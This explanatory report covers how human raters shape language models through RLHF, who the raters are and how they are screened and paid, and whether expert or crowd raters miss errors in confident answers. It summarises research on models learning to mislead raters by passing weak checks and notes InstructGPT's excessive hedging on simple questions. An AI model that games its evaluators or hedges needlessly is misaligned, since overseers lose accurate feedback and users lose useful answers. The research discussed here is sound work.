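# Who rates AI training outputs, and whether expert raters select for persuasive rather than accurate answers

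## How human ratings train a language model

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge the models' answers, then train the models on those judgements. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them annotators, labelers or evaluators. Some come from a general online workforce, while others hold credentials in the subject they rate. Their judgements shape what a model writes for all its users, so it matters whether raters pick answers that are correct or ones that convince them.

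A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It writes by drawing one fragment after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. After this training, the model can write fluently and has stored a lot of information, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. A later phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Most human judgement enters in this phase, and the best-known method for using it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then train the first model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

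### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a model that can already follow simple instructions receives the prompt "Why is it colder in winter?" The model picks its words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and developers collect two of them. According to answer A, the Earth's axis is tilted, so the sun is lower and the days are shorter in winter. According to answer B, the Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle, and the planet is farther from the sun in winter. Answer A is correct. Answer B is brief and sounds scientific, but it is wrong because the Earth is closest to the sun in early January, during the northern winter.

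In a preference comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers rely on this method partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters often record their preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Developers usually keep only which answer won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. Raters can also rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

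The winning answer is only better than the other one on the screen, and Lambert points out that it is often not correct in any absolute sense. If both answers to the winter question had given the distance from the sun as the cause, the rater would still have picked one, and the developers would have used that choice in the same way.

Developers collect new comparisons as the model changes. They prefer comparisons of answers from a recent version of the model being trained, because other models write differently and comparisons of their answers are less useful. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor provides weekly batches over about six weeks. Meta collected comparisons in 14 rounds for Llama 2.

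### From picks to scores

A model in training writes far too many answers for people to judge each one, so developers train a reward model to stand in for the raters. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added component. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r.

To fit the scores to the raters' picks, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

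P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A. On the right, r_A and r_B are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

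If 70% of raters prefer answer A, setting the left side to 0.7 and solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% majority gives a gap of about 2.2, and an even split gives a gap of zero.

Training produces these gaps between scores by minimizing an average penalty. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, the penalty is 0.36 for each pick of A and 1.20 for each pick of B, which averages 0.61 when raters split 70 to 30 in favor of A. Equal scores would average 0.69. A gap of 2 would average 0.73, because the reward model would give too low a probability to B, which 30% of the raters chose. The average is lowest at a gap of 0.85. Each pair doesn't need many raters, because the reward model uses one set of parameters for the whole dataset, so a pattern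 in some picks carries over to similar answers that no rater has seen. It is much less certain how well the pattern carries over to answers unlike those in the data.

The formula uses only scores and raters' picks, so it does not measure whether an answer is true. If 70% of the raters had preferred B, the distance-from-the-sun answer, the same arithmetic would have scored it 0.85 higher than the other answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as representing "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". The score therefore depends on how much raters check the facts and how much they go by confident prose. Usually it will reflect some mixture, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

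Reducing a judgement to one number requires a strong assumption. A rater might prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) names this as a limit of the standard method. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of slides that accompanies Lambert's textbook, adds that people's preferences drift as they work and depend on how the question is framed. Lambert still calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

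### Training on the score

Raters take no direct part in the next step. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model. The effect, in the summary of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of the others. Pursued without restraint, a high score can lead to strange text that happens to suit the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. What they maximise is, on average,

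score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets how much it counts.

The choice of β strongly affects how the model treats a divided vote. In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the model was equally likely to write A and B before training, and β is 1, the gap of 0.85 makes A more likely than B by a ratio of 7 to 3, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, but a weak penalty can still make the model almost always give an answer that only 70% of raters preferred.

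Some developers leave out the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the picked answer relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the raters' picks shape the language model with either method.

### Correctness, the rating and the imitation of the rating

Whether this process favours correct answers depends on three quantities that are easy to run together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, define them as follows:

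- **Correctness** is what developers actually want from an answer to a factual question or a programming task. Establishing it typically takes expert evaluators working without a time limit, often several of them, which costs too much to do on a large scale.
- **The human rating** is the judgement that developers collect in practice, typically from one person with limited time. It can differ from correctness because people miss errors.
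- **The reward model's score** is an automatic imitation of the human rating, and it is the quantity that training raises.

In the winter example, answer B is incorrect whether or not a rater picks it. The reward model may or may not predict the rater's choice.

The programming part of the study by Wen and colleagues shows how the three can be measured separately. A language model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. A unit test checks whether a program gives the expected output for a chosen input. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Students experienced in Python provided the human rating. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

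The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a simpler substitute. In a pilot, their raters had relied on simple tests of their own, averaging 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings (1 would be a perfect match), close to the 0.63 correlation between one human rater and another. Correctness predicted the ratings less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

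A better reward model, or more comparisons to train it on, brings the score closer to the human rating. Neither makes the ratings themselves more accurate, because a reward model that imitated the raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

### Other human input, and substitutes for raters

People also contribute to training in ways other than comparing answers. They write example answers, which developers train the model to imitate, usually before RLHF begins. They score single answers, for instance from 1 to 5, or mark each step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. The thumbs-up button in a chat product is a score with two values. They correct faulty answers by rewriting them or describing what is wrong. They also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. A rubric for the winter question might include whether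 the answer mentions the tilt of the axis and whether it avoids the claim about distance. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a survey of automatic scoring methods, Gehrmann (2025) notes that the developers of Google's Gemini 2.5 describe rubric-based scoring as an important part of its post-training.

Developers also replace human raters with AI raters and automatic checks. An AI rater is a language model that judges one or more answers to a prompt, following instructions it is given. It costs much less than a person. An automatic check is a program that tests an answer, for example by running code against unit tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

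An automatic check can score an answer without relying on anyone's impression of it, but only for what it tests. A program that passes two tests can still fail the other 32. Many requests have no such check, because no unit test can establish that a summary is fair or that advice is sound. Gehrmann finds that reward models are less central where answers can be verified, but does not regard them as obsolete elsewhere.

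### What laboratories disclose about the mix

Leading laboratories still use human comparisons to train their models. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its summary how much of the feedback comes from people and how much from AI raters. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning, feedback that users submit through thumbs buttons, and synthetic data (data that AI models generate). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training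 Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions human-generated text, synthetic data and material that experienced professionals helped to create.

Other disclosures have the same gap. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of the European summaries and found vague and incomplete information among them. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marked Google as "Not disclosed" on its methods of acquiring data, a category that includes both human annotation and generation by models. Lambert (2026) describes the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a given commercial model's behaviour comes from human raters' choices. Controlled evidence on how ratings affect a model has to come largely from models that researchers can train themselves, such as the much smaller models of about seven billion parameters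 used by Wen and colleagues.

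## Who the raters are and how they are chosen

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper describing who had rated its models' answers and how it had chosen those people. Both companies used small groups of raters, and neither sought out experts. By 2026, recruiting firms were supplying AI companies with tens of thousands of lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals, some at several hundred dollars an hour. The firms choose these people in several ways, only some of which test whether a rater can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

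### The small teams of 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted people who would notice harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They used four checks:

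- Candidates flagged sensitive passages, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

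The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the writing. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement.

None of the four checks tested knowledge of a particular subject, and OpenAI generally told these crowd raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree and none had a doctorate. Most were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers really cared about.

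*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its raters. Anthropic began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It then assessed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. Those who did well went on a "select" list and stayed with the project. Anthropic also hired people on Upwork after a similarly light check.

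The researchers conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations with a model probably also judge its answers better. Choosing raters this way was also practical, since reading a few conversations is easier than checking hundreds of ratings. They did not filter raters by how often they agreed with Anthropic's researchers. When they measured this afterwards, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time on a two-way choice, where random choices would agree half the time.

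Raters who were good at conversation did not reliably check facts. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The raters still often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. Bai and colleagues write that they had not expected the raters to do much fact-checking.

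### From generalists to specialists

Crowd raters still did much of this work after 2022, sometimes on questions far outside their knowledge. Google's contractors are the best-documented case. Some of those who reviewed answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Contractors at GlobalLogic, another company that rates answers for Google, could at first skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", under a rule like OpenAI's. A new rule told them not to skip prompts requiring specialised knowledge and to rate at least the parts they understood, according to a TechCrunch report of December 2024 relayed by Android Authority.

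In September 2025, the Guardian reported on a rater who was working on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer and imagined a patient sitting in a car, reading the text she was editing. GlobalLogic's US raters earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. In its headline, the Guardian described these workers as training Google's AI "to seem smart" (reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*). Google rejected that description. A spokesperson said that the ratings help the company measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

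GlobalLogic seemed to be using human ratings to train an automatic rater, according to internal documents described in a WIRED report that Slashdot quotes in *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. If Google used such a rater to score answers during training, the human judgements would affect the model indirectly, but the documents as reported don't establish that it did. The WIRED report also describes "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a doctorate. They typically included writers, teachers and people from creative fields, so a rater with an advanced degree was not necessarily an expert in the subject of a given prompt.

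xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the clearest move towards specialists. It employs many of its raters directly and calls them AI tutors. On 12 September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which cites Business Insider. The people dismissed were generalists. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) puts the loss at about a third of the team and reports that xAI promised to hire ten times as many specialist tutors. Before the layoffs, xAI had used subject tests to sort its tutors, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*.

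The following spring, the company was looking for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach its chatbot Grok about leveraged loans and distressed debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). But by early June, xAI had paused hiring specialists, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). It still had hundreds of experts on the team that month, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

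According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become very good at sounding intelligent but remained too unreliable for much real work. Software was an exception, because a program can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write down what counts as good work in fields without such a check. This explanation for the wider change is a journalist's account of the industry's thinking, not a measurement. It does fit the companies' behaviour, since they wouldn't need to pay a lawyer's rate for judgements that any fluent reader could supply.

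### The recruiting firms and what they pay

Most AI companies reach these experts through intermediaries. Mercor, a San Francisco company, has received the most press coverage. It started in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers, according to 凤凰网.

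The firms supply their own workforce figures and count different things. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims a network of over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article citing Fast Company. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with university degrees. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, says it has hundreds of thousands of gig workers and advertises Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records among its experts.

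Some members of a large network may do little or no work. Mercor's total daily pay works out to about $930 per contractor per week, or a little over eight hours of work at the company's stated average of $111 an hour. Rating AI answers is therefore probably closer to a side job than a profession for most of its contractors.

Pay depends heavily on the field. Some of the highest advertised rates appear in Emarat Al Youm's *تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه* (2026), an Arabic report on AI training work, and in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* gives the rate for non-specialists.

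| Rater | Pay per hour | Recruiter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-capital partner | up to $1,000 | Surge AI | Emarat Al Youm |
| Management consultant or investment banker | $300–500 | Surge AI | Emarat Al Youm |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | not named | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatrist | up to $350 | Mercor | Emarat Al Youm |
| Physician | $110–250 | Mercor | Dagens PS |
| Chemist with an advanced degree | up to $200 | Alignerr | Emarat Al Youm |
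| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | not named | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Mercor | Dagens PS |
| Generalist | $50–60 | Mercor | Mercor |
| Rater of Google's AI answers | $16–21 | GlobalLogic | Futurism |

Except for the last row, these are advertised rates, and typical earnings are lower than the rates at the top of the table. Reported averages for Mercor range from $105 to Foody's figure of about $125. Mercor's compilation of job-site data puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour. Dagens PS mentions workers on LinkedIn who said they were paid close to €3 an hour.

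Many raters are still not specialists. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. Raters are usually independent contractors, and Scale AI and Surge AI have both faced legal claims that they misclassified employees as contractors. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement covering claims of misclassification and unpaid time, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site.

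### What the experts are asked to do

Comparing two answers is now only part of the job. Much of the newer work begins with a problem that the model can't solve, which workers call a stumper. A doctor writes a clinical case, or a lawyer writes a legal question, then checks that the model gets it wrong and corrects the answer. Even specialists now find it difficult to come up with such problems. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour.

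Experts also write the ideal answer to a question, called a golden output, and the rubric that explains what makes it ideal. Some write out their reasoning step by step, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning, so that a model can imitate it. 凤凰网 describes a long chain of such work, in which some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to judge a chatbot's answers. One worker, a former journalist the report calls Katya, joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took her hours.

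The most elaborate projects simulate a whole workplace. Mercor gives a team of consultants, lawyers or bankers its own email accounts and calendars. The team acts out a business assignment, such as deciding whether a fictional mining company should enter the data-centre market, and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then looks for tasks within the fictional company that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them.

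How easily a persuasive answer can mislead a rater depends on the task. Someone who compares two finished answers can choose the better-written one over the more accurate one. Someone who writes a rubric before seeing the answers can't be swayed by their style, though the rubric can still reward polish if its author considers polish part of good work. A stumper requires the expert to know the correct answer. If the expert is mistaken, the model's correct answer is recorded in the data as a failure.

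### What each screening method selects for

Almost every recruiter looks at credentials first. For its generalist role, Mercor wants a current or recent master's student, or someone with two to three years of experience and a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution". A degree is evidence that a person once learned a subject, but weak evidence of how carefully they will read the fortieth answer of the day. It also helps only if the answers are about that subject, and often they aren't. Katya had experience in journalism and marketing, but after her first project ended, she evaluated conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising their English.

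Applicants then usually have an interview with an AI system. Mercor's generalist listing describes a three-minute conversation that assesses research and reasoning skills. Katya spoke to a male voice called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. According to Bianet, AI interviewers also count filler words such as "um", measure words per minute, and treat cadence and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. If so, these interviews favour fluent speakers, who won't necessarily notice a wrong dosage in a well-written paragraph. Mercor says that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, but that rate depends on how many people apply as well as on how strict the selection is. Some applicants with doctorates reported on Reddit that they could see no pattern in who got in.

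Tests with known answers, such as xAI's subject tests, come closest to measuring accuracy. A candidate who can solve a problem is better able to notice when a model has solved it wrongly, although solving and checking are not quite the same skill. The method requires a reliable answer key, so it works much better for calculations than for business advice or summaries.

Recruiters also judge people on samples of their work. Mercor gives its generalist candidates a short paid assessment, and in 2022 Anthropic judged its raters on conversations they had already produced. A sample shows how someone works, which a résumé can't, but the judgment depends on what the reviewer happens to notice. Anthropic reviewed only its most prolific workers for the original "select" list, so a slow and careful rater could have been left off without anyone reading their work.

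All of these methods rely on the person who passed the screening doing the work unaided. Data companies prohibit AI use because their customers are paying for human judgement, but the temptation is strong. One retail expert said in the 凤凰网 report that, as deadlines tightened, she began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompts so that the models would fail to answer them.

### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

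The remaining method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is to compare a candidate's ratings with reference ratings, usually the researchers' own. It screens out people who click at random or misunderstand the task, but it also selects people who like the same kinds of answers as the researchers.

Suppose a screening test contains 100 pairs of answers, and candidates must agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them to pass. In 60 pairs one answer is plainly better, and every competent candidate picks it. In the other 40, the choice between a cautious answer and a direct one is a matter of taste, and the researchers always prefer the cautious one. A candidate who usually likes caution agrees with them on 32 of the 40 and scores 92%. A candidate who usually likes directness also judges all 60 clear pairs correctly but agrees on only 8 of the others, and fails with 68%.

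The reward model then learns from the raters who pass the screening. If half the applicants preferred cautious answers and half preferred direct ones, the full group would split evenly on the 40 pairs, and the model would score both kinds of answer equally. After the screening, 80% of the picks go to the cautious answer, so by the Bradley–Terry formula it scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, even though the answers themselves haven't changed. The test also penalises candidates who are right where the researchers are wrong, since someone who catches five mistakes in the reference ratings loses five points.

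Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this influence, writing that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they also wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Their paper includes a likely example, which came from the instructions rather than the screening. They had told raters to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors, including what the pumpkin was made of.

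The same paper also has evidence that the screening made little difference. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used none of their ratings for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more (77% against 73%). But this is a coarse test, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions and most people would have seen which model was better whatever their taste. The result is much weaker evidence about how raters choose between two competent answers that differ in caution or length.

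Passing on the researchers' preferences is not always bad. If they checked the facts before making the reference ratings, a candidate who agrees with them probably checks facts too, and the screening raises accuracy. The screening selects people with similar impressions if the researchers went by impression. A 75% cutoff is also fairly strict for a matter of judgement, since researchers in earlier OpenAI work on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Anthropic avoided this filter and hoped that a diverse group would make up for the extra noise. Its researchers' taste could still influence the selection, because they decided which conversations counted as sophisticated.

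### What the laboratories keep private

OpenAI's 2022 paper gives the number of raters, selection criteria, cutoffs, agreement rates and excerpts from the instructions, and it acknowledges the raters by name. For the expert raters of 2026, the public record consists mostly of recruiters' advertisements and interviews with workers. It doesn't show which group of experts rated which model, or how often the experts agreed with one another or with a reference.

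Many of the workers couldn't fill these gaps because they don't know which AI company their work is for. Projects have code names, and managers call the company only "the client". Workers who figure out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows people to say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. On public forums, workers on a project called Raven called it Poe as a precaution.

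In 2022, Bai and colleagues objected that private companies were making decisions about preference data "in an opaque manner". They proposed that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise create a high-quality dataset for everyone to use, and they planned to release their own comparisons. Four years later, people inside the supply chain were estimating its size from the names of their teams. Members of one team, Management Consulting World No. 133, could guess from its name that they had hundreds or possibly thousands of colleagues on the project.

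## What expertise means in a rater, and where expert and crowd ratings differ

Recruiters usually call a rater an expert because of a degree or a job title. But a rater's ability to notice mistakes in a model's answer also depends on what they know about the subject, how well they check other people's work, and whether they realise when a question is beyond them. Researchers who compare expert and crowd raters choose their experts in different ways, so a result about one kind of expertise may not hold for another.

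### Four meanings of expertise

Suppose a cardiologist has three minutes to rate a model's answer to a patient with advanced kidney disease who has asked how to treat nerve pain. The answer is friendly and well organised. It recommends gabapentin, a common drug for nerve pain, at a normal dose for someone with healthy kidneys. That dose is much too high for this patient, because damaged kidneys remove gabapentin slowly and the drug would build up in the body.

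The cardiologist's credential is her medical degree and specialist qualification. But she specialises in hearts, and the answer is about kidneys.

A cardiologist's subject knowledge is what she could state if asked directly. She knows that failing kidneys change how the body handles drugs, because many heart patients also have kidney disease. She may not know the right dose of gabapentin, which cardiologists seldom prescribe.

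Finding errors in someone else's answer is a separate skill from knowing the subject. A rater who knows the right dose still has to notice the number in a fluent paragraph and check it against the patient's kidney function. Errors of omission are even harder to find, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy. When a well-calibrated rater feels 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time. A cardiologist who realises that she doesn't know a drug's dose can look it up or skip the task, but if she wrongly feels sure, she will approve the answer.

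These abilities combine to give a rough chance of catching the mistake:

P(catches it) = P(knows the dose) × P(notices the error, if she knows the dose) + P(doesn't know the dose) × P(looks it up successfully)

Suppose the cardiologist has a 40% chance of knowing the dose, a 60% chance of noticing the error if she does, and a 20% chance of looking the dose up successfully if she doesn't. She catches the mistake 36% of the time. A kidney specialist who reads just as quickly but has a 95% chance of knowing the dose catches it 58% of the time. A crowd rater with no medical knowledge who looks up every dose, and succeeds 70% of the time, does better than either doctor. These numbers are invented, and three minutes is rarely enough to look everything up. But in this calculation, a credential helps only by making a rater more likely to know the dose, notice the error, or look the dose up successfully.

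There is slight evidence that people with similar credentials differ in skill. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) split ten degree holders into high and low scorers on a reasoning test. The high scorers disagreed with an answer key on 8% of GPT-4's answers and the low scorers on 34%, though a single doctoral student wrote the key.

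### Confident wording and missed errors

Crowd raters seem to overlook more factual errors when an answer is worded confidently. The main evidence is an early experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and recruited native English speakers on Prolific to judge them. One group marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5.

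In the first round, which covered 900 answers, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters also marked more factual errors in an answer when the researchers showed it under the wrong question, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form a general impression of an answer, and that this impression affects which errors they think they see.

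In the second round, the researchers changed the tone of the answers with instructions that the raters couldn't see. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd raters marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rate. The percentages below are the share of answers in which each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

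| Tone of the answers | Crowd raters | The authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. If the subset the researchers checked was typical, the crowd raters caught at most about 9% of the assertive answers with factual errors, compared with at most 57% of the cautious ones. The same pattern appeared when an answer misrepresented information in the request. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

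The "experts" in this experiment were the authors. They were language-model researchers, and probably knew no more than the crowd raters about making sloe gin, the subject of one prompt. Their advantage was care and, most likely, time. The crowd raters were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. At the reported median of over £13 an hour, they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The experiment therefore compares quick checking with careful checking, and provides little evidence about the effect of credentials or specialist knowledge.

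The authors also knew what they were testing and describe their labels as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Their percentages correspond to 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, samples small enough that chance could explain the higher error rate in the assertive text. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, although a stricter idea of what counts as an error could account for some of it.

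Another group of crowd raters scored how assertive each answer was, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with the scores for overall quality. They were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", so their scores cover persuasiveness as well as assertiveness. Language complexity correlated less strongly with quality, at 0.53. Neither correlation establishes a cause. Raters may have liked answers because they were assertive, or good answers may have seemed more assertive to them.

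Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same perceived quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Searches of the preprint literature found no direct replication with independent experts. Such a replication would need specialists who check answers in their own field without knowing the hypothesis, and crowd raters who get the same amount of time. Without both, an experiment can't separate the effect of specialists' knowledge from the effect of the time they spend reading.

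### What trained readers look for

Training in a subject can also change what a rater considers good. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked people to compare short literary passages by human writers and AI models, all imitating well-known authors. The expert judges were the 28 writers who had produced the human passages, and they never judged their own work. Nearly all were students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Prolific. Neither group knew which passages came from a model.

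The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt with sample excerpts. The lay judges preferred the AI passages and mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, often writing that a passage was "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and the experts preferred the AI passages in 62% of cases. The lay judges still preferred AI writing. So the difference between expert and lay judgement varied with the quality of the imitation. Neither group's preference counts as an error, because a literary passage has no correct answer.

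### The same answers rated by both groups

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, allows a much larger comparison. It contains 10,461 preference comparisons between answers from six models, on 5,323 prompts. Two crowd raters and two expert raters, from a pool of 227 people, judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, the experts have graduate degrees in the relevant field, so MultiPref compares groups with different credentials. Miranda and colleagues assumed "no variability" among the raters within each group and left a closer look at that variation to future work.

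*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. About half of the dataset therefore has no expert verdict without a rule for settling splits. The choice of rule changes how often experts and crowd raters name opposite winners, from 2.5% of comparisons if splits count as ties to 29.8% if the researcher settles them in favour of whichever answer appeared as A.

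Jha avoided this problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, because comparisons that raters within each group agree on are probably easier.

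These differences are not necessarily due to expertise. Suppose every rater in both groups has an 80% chance of preferring answer A, and nobody calls a tie. Two raters both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. Among comparisons where each group is unanimous, the groups will name opposite winners at a rate of

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² ≈ 11%.

Two identical groups can therefore differ as much as the experts and crowd raters did. A useful check would be to compare the rate of disagreement between two experts with the rate between an expert and a crowd rater. Jha reports only the first.

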